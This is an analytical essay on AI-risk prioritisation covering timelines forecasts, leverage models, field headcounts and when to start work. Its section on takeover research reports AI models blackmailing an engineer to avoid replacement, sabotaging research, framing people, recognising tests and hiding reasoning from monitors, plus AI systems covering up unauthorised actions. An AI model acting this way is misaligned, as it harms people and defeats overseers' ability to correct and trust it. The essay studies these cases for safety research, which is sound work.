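Readers may disagree about China, but that affects the order of Mia's scenarios less than they might expect. If a Chinese lead were no more dangerous than an American one and the rest of the table stayed the same, the products would be about 0.22, 0.31 and 0.20. The later rows also favour 2035, although Mia and Will based some of them on worries about China too.

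They have little confidence in the numbers, and Mia describes several as guesses too hard to explain. Both initially expected the future to look best if AI came late, and they say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. They consider the rectangle more important than the estimates.

That seems right, especially since their estimates for the same year differ by a factor of nearly five. Most of the gap comes from one row, where Mia thinks good enough values are likely to prevail in 2027 and Will gives them a 16% chance. The gap barely affects comparisons between dates, because each author is fairly consistent across them. But it matters a lot when choosing between preventing takeover and improving the future. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 90%, then on Mia's 2027 estimate, adding one percentage point to the value of the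 future does about 4 times as much good as taking one point off the takeover risk. On Will's estimate, it does about 20 times as much. Adding a point to the value could be far harder than taking one off the risk, though.

Gradual disempowerment has no separate row, although the note lists it elsewhere as a plausibly important threat. Some of it might show up as bad values or poor reflection. If it deserves its own row, the result depends on whether disempowerment is worse when AI arrives early or late. For example, if people have an 80% chance of avoiding it after AI arrives in 2027 and a 90% chance after 2035, the advantage of 2035 on Mia's estimates grows from 1.3 to about 1.5. That advantage would shrink if disempowerment happened faster in the later scenario, perhaps because firms already depended on AI by then.

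### Different dates for researchers and funders

Even if a scenario after 2035 would lead to a better future, working on it isn't useful for someone who can do very little to prevent takeover in it. Forethought therefore also asked how much takeover risk people could remove at each date.

If advanced AI arrives later, resources have more time to grow. The effective altruism movement has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates it would be about two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. But governments and other funders would also have eight more years to notice the problem, and a slower takeoff would give them longer to respond. With less risk remaining and more people working on it, each person might have fewer good opportunities.

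Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could remove enough extra risk in the 2027 scenario to make up for its less valuable future. But funders can't easily spend tens of billions of dollars well when new organisations have under two years to hire and train people. If AI comes later and improves more slowly, funders may be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems to do research while humans can still control them. Funders should therefore lean towards scenarios closer to 2035.

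Work to improve the future after AI takeover has been avoided, such as preventing coups or helping the public reason better, does the most good in scenarios where people are most likely to avoid takeover. Forethought thinks this favours late scenarios, because by then people will have done more safety research, and a slow takeoff would make it easier to use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones. Early scenarios have one advantage, though. AI that arrives soon is more likely to learn from human writing, as today's systems do, which may make it unusually easy to give it human values.

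The group is unsure whether people could improve the future more if AI came late. People would understand the problem better by then, but safety researchers currently work at or with the leading AI companies and might have much less influence over a government project or one in China. The group tentatively recommends that people working to improve the future focus on scenarios where AI arrives around 2045. For preventing takeover, it thinks people have the most leverage if AI arrives in 2 to 10 years, with direct work most useful toward the short end of that range and funding toward the long end.

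### Planning for AI in 3 years or 100

Two months later, Toby Ord argued in *Broad Timelines* that people should not believe in just one of these scenarios. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He reserves the term "transformative AI" for systems that could also take over the world if they were misaligned.

Ord uses such a wide range partly because well-informed people disagree, and he thinks it would be arrogant to assume that nearly everyone on the other side is wrong. His other reason is that many forecasters are themselves unsure. He cites a forecast by Kokotajlo, a leading figure among people with short timelines. Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all mental work, but he gave only a 27% chance that this would happen by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance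 that it would happen after 2050.

Ord warns ministers against using this uncertainty as a reason to pick the most convenient date or to wait until the date becomes clear, because by the time everyone agrees, only crude responses may be left. He wants governments, academics and civil society to *hedge* against early AI, which means giving it more attention than its probability alone warrants because the world would be least prepared for it. But he thinks people who work on AI risk are already hedging strongly, and may even have bet on AI coming early.

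Betting on early AI can lead people to design plans around the current president, leading companies and technology. Large language models did not exist nine years before Ord wrote. By 2035, today's leading companies may have gone bankrupt, and American restrictions on chip exports may have pushed China into building a better chip industry of its own. Unemployment could also have made the public far more willing to regulate AI, which might make some policies that look impossible today easy to pass.

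Late arrival would also leave time for projects that take years to pay off, such as founding a research field, building an organisation or training students. Ord uses the example of a book, which takes about five years to plan, sell to a publisher, write, publish and reach enough readers to matter. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. If the book would be useless after that, it keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have:

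value kept = value if there is time × (1 − chance that AI arrives first)

The same formula gives the advantage a slow project needs over something that pays off immediately.

| Chance that AI arrives first | Value kept | How many times as good the slow project must be |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 65% | 35% | 2.9 |
| 90% | 10% | 10 |

People's best option is often several times better than their second best, so Ord guesses that a project taking 5 to 10 years would remain the best choice about half the time. He adds that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can matter more than the chance of being too late. If neglect makes immediate work three times as valuable, a book with a 20% chance of coming too late has to be almost four times as good as the immediate alternative in other respects to match it.

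Ord kept his 2038 median in a podcast interview recorded in July, which Wiblin (2026) published as *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He said that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value and still be worth doing if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact. Such projects must be rare, but for the people who have one, it is worth doing even if timelines are quite short. He recommends that people specialise, so that nobody needs to prepare personally for every date. Those who can achieve something now should keep doing it, and others should build institutions that will take a decade.

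### The case for still aiming early

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with many of Ord's points but replied that most people should still focus on short timelines. He gave AI about a 25% chance of fully automating AI research in less than two and a half years, and a 50% chance in less than five. He thought deferring to other experts would widen his range and push his median later, but wouldn't make much difference.

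Greenblatt thinks early scenarios have more leverage for reasons besides being neglected. People can design work more precisely for a world that has changed less. They also tend to think more concretely about things that will happen soon, which may protect them from some biases. And he expects early arrival to be riskier, which he thinks usually gives people more risk to remove.

He also expects short-timeline work to transfer better than long-timeline work, and to do little harm if AI comes late. One reader doubted that the harm would be small, because AI companies have used the possibility of imminent AI to justify building it themselves. Another replied that the advice wasn't meant for those companies' employees, but the example shows that a mistaken belief in short timelines can do harm as well as waste effort.

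The counterargument he took most seriously was close to Forethought's. If a large share of work should go towards improving the future, and that work has more leverage when AI comes late, then more people should plan for late AI. He did not agree with either premise at the time, but was very uncertain about both.

Oscar Delaney, who had commented on drafts of Forethought's note, listed considerations on both sides but did not claim to know which were stronger. Several depend on a person's position or views. Many people in AI safety are young and will have far more influence in ten years, while those already in key jobs at AI companies or in government can act now. Someone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to regulate AI has a reason to prepare for its successors.

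Two of his considerations seem to conflict. If the overall risk is low, most of the remaining danger probably lies in unusually early scenarios, so people should work on those. If the overall risk is very high, early scenarios may be nearly hopeless, and people should work on later ones, where they have a better chance of success.

Both can be true under a common model in which each unit of effort has the most effect when success and failure are equally likely, and less as either becomes certain. In the logistic version, the effect is proportional to s × (1 − s), where s is the chance of success.

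Suppose people have a 60% chance of avoiding takeover if AI comes early and a 90% chance if it comes late. The effect of work on the problem is proportional to the chance of avoiding takeover times the chance of takeover, which is 0.24 in the early scenario and 0.09 in the late one. The same effort therefore removes about 2.7 times as much risk in the early scenario. For a pessimist who puts the chances of avoiding takeover at 5% and 50%, the products are 0.0475 and 0.25, so effort achieves about five times as much in the late scenario. Greenblatt's claim that riskier scenarios have more leverage can therefore fail when takeover is very likely, but it seems reasonable for anyone who thinks an early takeover is a serious possibility that people could still prevent.

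Delaney also argued that people can switch from early to late scenarios more easily than the other way round, which gives early work an advantage even when both dates are equally likely. Suppose 300 researchers think AI is equally likely to arrive in 5 or 10 years. If it hasn't arrived after 5 years, all 300 can spend the next 5 preparing for the later date, for a total of 1,500 years of work. The early date would get as much work only if all 300 started on it immediately. Delaney noted an exception for community building and other work that people can't rush at the end.

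### What changed by December 2026

Forethought, Ord and Greenblatt made these arguments before the forecasts changed in November. In August, the forecasts in the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved only slightly. One of its simplest methods extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, and that the gain (the speedup minus 1) doubled every five months. He expected a company to prefer AI to its human programmers once the speedup reached 20. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. If the gain doubled every three and a half months, as an adjusted reading of surveys at Anthropic suggested, the date would be around November 2027.

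Then METR estimated how much research at Anthropic had sped up. Lifland and colleagues inferred from the result that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. Their simple extrapolations now put the arrival of an AI that could replace every human AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they adjusted the full model to match the new estimate, it gave a median of February 2027.

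| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | March 2026, repeated in July | Transformative AI | Median 2038, 80% interval 3 to 100 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | April and May 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | Median 2050, if it arrives by 2100 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | AI that can replace all human AI researchers | 50% before 2029 |
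| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can replace all human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all mental work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | AI that can replace all human AI researchers | Somewhat below 50% in 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The forecasts in the table also date different milestones, which explains some of the apparent disagreement. Mowshowitz reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz thinks humanity could pass its point of no return in 2027, but he considers that unlikely. He worries that some people have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

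The evidence behind the November forecasts has weaknesses. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of a doubled pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

Karthik Tadepalli published an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but later became less comfortable with it. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that evidence about automating AI research can't show whether automated researchers would quickly produce AI that beats experts at everything else, because they might still lack data from other fields. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the explanation for faster progress, but not faster growth in computing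 power for experiments. If computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, progress could have been about 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

Tadepalli also doubts how much AI helps each researcher. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. He calculates that if the speedup were even sevenfold, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team, which he takes to imply a speedup of only about 1.3 times.

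These objections are good reasons to doubt a date in 2027, but weaker reasons to return to the forecasts of a year ago. Todd found that what AI company leaders predicted for the next six months would have been a pretty good forecast for 6 to 18 months out. Giving equal weight to Ord's forecast and to that of Lifland and colleagues puts the chance of extremely capable AI before 2028 at very roughly 20% to 35%. This estimate probably overstates Ord's disagreement, since his forecast predates METR's report and sets a higher bar.

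Early scenarios can become more likely without offering more leverage. When Forethought published its note, the end of 2027 was 23 months away. It is now about 13 months away, and the group thought takeover work had the greatest leverage in a range that starts at two years. Someone already working on AI control or advising a government may still find 2027 the best scenario to target. If they consider it twice as likely as the 2035 scenario, Mia's and Will's estimates favour 2027 as long as that person could remove at least 65% to 80% or so as much risk there as in 2035. A student who would finish training in 2029 has almost no leverage over the 2027 scenario, however likely it has become.

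Slow projects have lost value too. Suppose someone puts the chance that AI transforms the world before 2028 at 65%, the top of the range that Lifland and colleagues gave for AI better than top experts. A five-year book begun now would have to be at least 2.9 times as good as an immediate alternative, and more if the chance of AI arriving between 2028 and 2031 is included. On Ord's forecast, it would need to be only 1.25 times as good.

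### Late AI is different from a slow threat

Long timelines, in which advanced AI arrives late, are different from slow threats, which do their damage gradually whenever AI arrives. For example, AI could automate its own development in 2027 and then push people out of the economy over 15 years. It could also arrive in 2045 and take over within weeks.

A person can accept everything Greenblatt said about short timelines and still work on gradual disempowerment. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, firms may start handing over skilled work soon, and rules about who controls and profits from AI will matter sooner too. Early arrival makes both near-term and slow threats more urgent, so it could shift effort from one to the other only if it raised the value of work on one more than the other.

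The harm could still lag well behind the technology. Ord suggested in Wiblin's interview that a superintelligent system might start out like a brilliant graduate, without the experience and trust that senior jobs require. He thought it might need six months to 20 years to catch up, depending on the job. This delay would give people more time before they lost their influence, though they could pass the point of no return long before AI ran most companies.

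That possibility weakens one of the simplest arguments for concentrating on early AI, which is that people can work on late scenarios later if AI does not arrive early. When AI is decades away, postponing most of the work may do little damage. But if AI arrives soon and its harm builds up over decades, the deadline for preventing that harm could be only a few years away. In the example, all 300 researchers could turn to the later date after five years because its deadline was still ahead, but switching then would be too late for a slow threat that had already become irreversible.

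Ord's book calculation also changes for a slow threat. He assumed the book would be worthless once transformative AI arrived. A book about protecting democratic control from AI could still be useful several years after that. If it kept half its value in the one case in five where AI came first, it would be worth 90% of its full value instead of 80%. But if businesses and governments became too dependent on AI to change course even before transformative AI arrived, the book would be worth less than 80%.

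Forethought recommends focusing on scenarios where AI arrives late, such as 2045, because people are more likely to avoid takeover in them, which makes improvements to the rest of the future more valuable. Forethought doesn't claim that the threats to that future will also arrive late, or that people should wait to work on them, and it points out that some work for late scenarios needs to start now.

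The rectangle has limited implications for slow threats. Suppose the chance of takeover is 10%, and a person could reduce either that risk by two percentage points or the risk of a later, slow catastrophe by one. Preventing takeover is the better choice unless the slow catastrophe is more than 55% likely. Below 55%, the slow risk mainly narrows the advantage of takeover work, and a person with a much better opportunity to reduce the slow risk should still take it.

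## How much work does each threat get, and does the work help?

Around a thousand people work on AI safety, mostly with takeover in mind, and perhaps a few dozen work on each of the other AI threats. These counts are rough and leave out the work people will do before each threat's point of no return, so the other threats may be less neglected than they look. It is much easier to check whether work on takeover is helping, at least with today's AI systems.

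### How many people, and how much money

80,000 Hours thinks that probably around 1,000 people research AI alignment and control. Control means preventing a disaster if alignment fails. It cites a 2025 count of about 600 full-time technical researchers at some 70 organisations and 500 people doing non-technical work (policy, governance and advocacy) at another 49. Strictly, only the 600 work on alignment and control. Some of the other 500 may already be working on slow threats.

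The analyst who made the count used each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and published research to guess how many people worked there on safety full-time. Readers found one organisation listed twice and thought the figures for Google DeepMind and Anthropic looked low. The count also misses people who spend only part of their week on safety. One reader noticed that the analyst's revisions kept raising the figures for past years, and suggested that the true number of technical researchers could be 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200. The field has also grown since the count. If technical staff kept increasing by 21% a year and non-technical staff by 30%, as before, the total would now be about 1,400.

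80,000 Hours puts spending on alignment and control at about $1 billion a year. This order-of-magnitude figure covers only government and grant funding, not what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. By the organisation's usual rule of ten full-time staff per million dollars, a billion would pay for 10,000 people, about nine times as many as the analyst counted. Computing costs might explain some of the gap, but 80,000 Hours deliberately chose a high estimate, and actual spending could be much lower.

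Far fewer people work on preventing someone from using AI to seize power. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar (2025) knew of a few dozen people, not all of them full-time, at a handful of organisations. The only public grant round Hadshar knew of in September 2025 was worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. These figures are probably too low because they include only what 80,000 Hours had come across.

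There is no separate count of the people working on gradual disempowerment. 80,000 Hours says only that the number of people working on many other AI risks is in the tens, and it doesn't explain how it knows. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* puts gradual disempowerment among its "emerging priorities", which it considers more speculative than the problems at the top of the list.

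| Route | People | Money | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | About 600 technical researchers, plus some of 500 people in policy and related work | Up to about $1 billion a year from governments and grants | A 2025 estimate for each organisation, and a rough upper estimate of funding |
| People using AI to seize power | A few dozen | $4 million in one public grant round, plus private money | People and grants known to 80,000 Hours in 2025 |
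| Gradual disempowerment | Perhaps tens | No figure | A general remark about neglected AI risks |
| Mistreatment of AI systems that may be conscious | A handful | No figure | An estimate with no stated method |

All these figures depend on what counts as working on the problem, and for pandemics the definition makes a large difference. According to 80,000 Hours, the world spent around $130 billion in 2024 on preventing and limiting disease outbreaks. The biosecurity expert Greg Lewis estimated that $1 billion to $10 billion of this would help against the worst pandemics. Probably less than $100 million goes to the measures that look most effective.

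The same is true of gradual disempowerment. Hardly anyone works on it by name, but many labour economists, competition lawyers and election officials work on parts of it. If 10,000 of them each spent 1% of their time on something that would help, they would do as much work as 100 full-time specialists, which is probably more than there are now.

### How much work each threat will get in time

The number of people working on a threat today can be a poor guide to how much work it will have received by its point of no return. Suppose 1,100 people work on takeover, which is two years from its point of no return, and 40 work on gradual disempowerment. The table shows how many researcher-years each threat would receive from now on if both fields grew at the same rate.

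| Threat and time left | Fields grow 10% a year | Fields grow 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover, 2 years | 2,400 | 2,800 |
| Gradual disempowerment, 5 years | 260 | 370 |
| Gradual disempowerment, 25 years | 4,100 | 47,000 |

Gradual disempowerment has 40 people working on it today. If it becomes irreversible in five years, it will receive a little over a tenth as much work as takeover. If it becomes irreversible in 25 years, it will receive 1.7 times as much work as takeover at the slower growth rate and 17 times as much at the faster one. A small headcount is therefore strong evidence of neglect only when the point of no return is close or the field is unlikely to grow.

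Putting more people on a neglected problem may also do harm. Hadshar warns that badly planned work on power concentration could backfire. For instance, stricter government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials, and publishing detailed scenarios could give ambitious people ideas for seizing power. Hadshar therefore advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, although direct work is probably the best option for those well placed to help.

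### What researchers can check about takeover

Researchers working on misaligned AI can often find out quickly whether an idea has worked. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce failures such as deception. The agents trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, then measured the result on public tests. The researchers chose these failures partly because such tests exist. Harder problems, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows, have no similar test of whether a solution works.

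Anthropic's work on blackmail shows that researchers can learn a lot from quick tests but can also be misled by them. In 2025, its researchers gave models a goal, an unethical way to achieve it, and access to fictional company emails. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an engineer planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's summary of its later attempt to fix the problem.

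*Teaching Claude Why*, the full account by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), compared different kinds of extra training, mostly on two smaller models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models finished their initial training before Anthropic published the scenarios, so that training could not have included them. The results below are averages for Sonnet 4 across three scenarios, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Tokens are the fragments of words that language models process.

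| Extra training | Tokens | How often the model misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI declines to misbehave in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| An AI declines and explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The last result is the most encouraging because the training differed so much from the test. In training, the AI only gave advice in a chat, but in the test it had to act on its own. The model trained this way also did best on a broader automated audit. The quality of the advice mattered most. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

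Researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good behaviour.

But a good test score didn't always mean a safer model. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods, had about the same blackmail rate, but Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike Sonnet's training.

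Sonnet 4.5 could also detect when researchers were testing it. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research into the inner workings of AI models, this is partly why the model scored 0% for misalignment in Anthropic's tests. The same doubt applies to *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for models from several developers. The later Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved well and gave full reasons for doing so in 99.5% of its scenarios. Successful training would produce such a score, but a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could score just as highly.

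Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, their Anthropic colleague Lindsey (2026) was less hopeful, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and had tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

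The two assessments are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that one kind of training carried over to new situations and another mostly didn't. Lindsey gives a general judgement rather than an experimental result, but it suggests that poor generalisation was still common after Anthropic had adopted the better methods. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, quoted in *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026), also considers generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment. As AI becomes more capable, people use it in situations less and less like its training.

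So a fall in misbehaviour from 22% to 1% doesn't mean that the risk of takeover has fallen by 95%. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether their methods will keep working as models improve, and they can't rule out that even Opus 4.5 would choose to do something catastrophic in some situations. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher writing as evhub (2025) considered most current models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones.

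Checking models for misbehaviour may also become harder. Researchers often do this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Work on takeover is tractable in that researchers can make and measure progress now, but they know much less about how far that progress will carry over to an AI able to seize control.

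### What researchers can check about slow threats

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) argues that nobody can claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it. The company uses fixed tests, monitors its models during training and use, and has people or systems try to expose bad behaviour. Nothing similar seems to exist for gradual disempowerment. 80,000 Hours doesn't think anyone has a convincing proposal for preventing it, so there is little to test yet.

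The closest attempts at measurement study how people use AI. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page describes a team that investigates how Claude affects the way people think, work and relate to one another. In March 2026 Anthropic published a study in which nearly 81,000 Claude users described how they use AI and what they hope for and fear from it. The team also measures how independently AI agents work in practice and shares data with outside researchers.

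These studies could show that people are handing more decisions to AI, but not whether they could take those decisions back. People who delegate half their work might still be able to stop tomorrow, while others might depend completely on AI for the tenth they delegate. It might be more useful to measure how long a hospital, bank or ministry could keep running without AI, and whether that time is getting shorter. A government could find out through drills like those organisations already hold for power cuts.

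Even with a good measure of dependence, researchers couldn't quickly tell whether a policy had worked. Kutasov and colleagues could train the same model in several ways and compare the results, but once a country passes a law, researchers can't observe what would have happened without it. They could compare countries with different laws, but the effects might take ten years to appear, and by then some of those countries might already have passed the point of no return.

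Work on preventing people from seizing power is easier to check in some respects. Hadshar thinks technical measures, such as auditing AI systems and protecting them from tampering, look quite tractable. For example, researchers could plant a hidden loyalty in a model and see whether auditors find it. But Hadshar thinks the economic forces concentrating power, such as AI replacing human workers, may be very hard to change. Researchers also can't test remedies for those forces in a laboratory.

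Quick feedback lets a field stop doing what doesn't work. Suppose 100 people have five years and start out split equally among ten approaches, only one of which is any good. If they can't tell which one it is and stay split, they do 50 person-years of useful work. If a test identifies it after the first year and everyone switches to it, they do 410.

An unreliable test can also lead everyone to work on the wrong approach. If this one picks a useless approach half the time, the field still does 210 years of useful work on average, far more than 50. But half the time it does only 10, all in the first year. A field that relies on quick tests should therefore keep some people on approaches that score badly, especially when a model might recognise the test.

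The lack of a test isn't evidence that slow threats are intractable. Hadshar says that people have tried so little against AI-enabled power concentration that it is hard to tell what works, and the same is probably true of gradual disempowerment. A first serious attempt would therefore be worth more than its direct results suggest, because it would help others decide whether to join. But someone who starts now will probably work for years without knowing whether the work is helping, and funders may prefer projects that show results sooner.

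### Whether one threat takes attention from another

Critics often complain that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about public debate on extreme risks, discusses a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. If the critics are right, warnings about takeover might also distract people from slow threats.

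*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the original complaint on 10,800 people, with hypotheses registered in advance. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 there and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential risk. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated various risks.

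Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the second increase could easily have been chance once the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

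One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the same correction. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from no effect. Together, the experiments are fairly good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction doesn't make people care less about immediate harms.

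These experiments are much weaker evidence about how researchers and funders choose between catastrophes. The immediate harms in the experiments included biased decisions, misinformation and job losses. Some of these could contribute to gradual disempowerment, but participants weren't asked about a lasting loss of human influence. More importantly, people can become more worried about two things at once, but researchers and funders have to divide limited time and money between them.

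Lindsey's team used to concentrate on a long-term effort to understand fully how AI models work. Over the past year it has moved much of its attention to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This shows how urgent problems can displace slower work when a team has limited staff. Both kinds of work concern alignment, though, so this isn't a case of takeover drawing people away from gradual disempowerment.

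When researchers switch threats, a small field loses a larger share of its people. If ten people left gradual disempowerment for takeover, the takeover field would grow by about 1%, while a gradual disempowerment field of 40 would shrink by a quarter. Some work avoids this tradeoff. Hadshar points out that alignment audits help against both takeover and power grabs, because they make it harder for either people or AI systems to tamper with a model's goals.

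Concern about one threat can also lead people to work on others. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, mainly because of misaligned AI. It later added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its list and began paying more attention to gradual disempowerment. Someone who comes to the organisation worried about AI takeover may now decide to work on power grabs or gradual disempowerment instead. Researchers would need to follow individual careers and grants over several years to find out whether more people move to these other threats this way than leave them for more urgent work.

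## Which kinds of work should be done early, and which can wait?

Someone working on a slow threat may not learn for years whether the work is helping, so it matters which parts they start with. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) gave one reason to delay work, nearsightedness, and four reasons to start soon: course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth. He concluded that people should spend more of the next decade choosing a direction, building skills and attracting others, and leave more of the research on specific dangers until later. At the time, he expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away.

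### Why a specific solution may be worth more later

Ord imagined someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might then find that AI was not the biggest danger, that another part of AI mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy would have achieved more. She couldn't have known this at the start, but she could have relied less on luck by waiting. Later researchers may also have better tools.

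Early work on gradual disempowerment could also turn out not to fit the problem. Suppose a lawyer spends 2027 designing a tax on companies that replace their staff with AI. By 2035, most of the relevant companies may never have had staff to replace. Or people may be losing influence fastest in government, because ministers can no longer judge the advice AI gives them, and the tax would not address that.

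Nearsightedness matters less for money, political influence and supporters, because people can decide later where to direct them.

### Four reasons to start early

*Course setting* means checking whether effort is going in the right direction, and redirecting it if not. The earlier someone corrects a mistake, the more years of work benefit. For example, most researchers in a small field might be studying job losses, when people's influence really depends on governments needing their taxes. Discovering this in 2027 would be far more useful than in 2032.

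*Self-improvement* is a lasting gain in what a person or organisation can do. An economist might learn how AI agents work before studying which decisions companies hand over to them.

Both take time away from the work itself. If someone spends t years on either, and this multiplies the value of each remaining year by k, it pays off only when the deadline is further away than

t × k ÷ (k − 1) years

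A year spent finding a direction that is twice as good is worthwhile if more than two years remain. If the new direction is only 20% better, more than six years must remain. A four-year PhD that triples someone's output is also worthwhile only if more than six years remain when it begins.

*Growth* means using work now to get more work later. Ord noted that money invested at a few percent a year buys twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting can grow a movement much faster, until the people easiest to reach have joined. He thought an early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work, though growing too fast might change a movement's values or make it collapse. For a slow threat, a professor could start a course on how institutions lose control of their own decisions, and some of the students might later teach it elsewhere.

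*Serial depth* is the number of steps that people must complete one after another. Suppose a country wants its hospitals to still be able to run without AI. Researchers need a year to develop a measure of dependence on AI and another year to see whether dependence is rising. The legislature then takes two years to pass a law, and the government takes a year to hire and train inspectors. If the work starts at the end of 2026, it finishes at the end of 2031. If it starts two years later, it finishes at the end of 2033, and extra staff can't make up much of the delay.

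### Ord's advice with less time left

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early could have less than a tenth of the value it would have later. Work on growth or direction could plausibly be worth ten times as much. These were rough estimates that assumed a long wait. In the survey he cited, the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median among a group of leading AI researchers was 2050.

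One way to adapt his figures is to assume that the penalty for early research and the bonus for growth both increase at a steady rate over 25 years. The table counts a year of specific research done just before the deadline as 1 and compares each kind of work with that.

| Years until the deadline | Specific research now | Growth work now | Growth work ÷ specific research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.10 | 10 | 100 |
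| 10 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Almost anyone should prefer growth work if 25 years are left, but a good researcher who is a poor recruiter should probably do research if only five are left. The table overstates the value of growth work over short periods, because new recruits need training before they can contribute. With the 2038 median from *Broad Timelines*, growth work would be about nine times as valuable as specific research.

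For a slow threat, the deadline is when it becomes irreversible, so someone who expects gradual disempowerment to reach that point in 2031 should use the five-year row.

Ord also made exceptions for some early research. People may need it to find out whether a risk is credible, to interest academics, or to keep a movement from becoming too abstract to attract anyone. All three reasons apply to gradual disempowerment.

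In 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum again highlighted its copy of the essay, originally from the Global Priorities Project, and asked whether people should have put more into growth over the past decade. One reader replied that they should have, because the movement still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems, and other work had repeatedly drawn people away from projects that were growing well.

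### A model of when to spend money

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, turned a similar trade-off into equations. They imagined a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI safety and wants the best possible chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) turns out well. Each year the funder can save money, spend it on research, or spend it on influence over how people develop AI. With Cook's default numbers, the three stocks change each year as follows, where ^ means "to the power of":

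change in money = interest − research spending − influence spending

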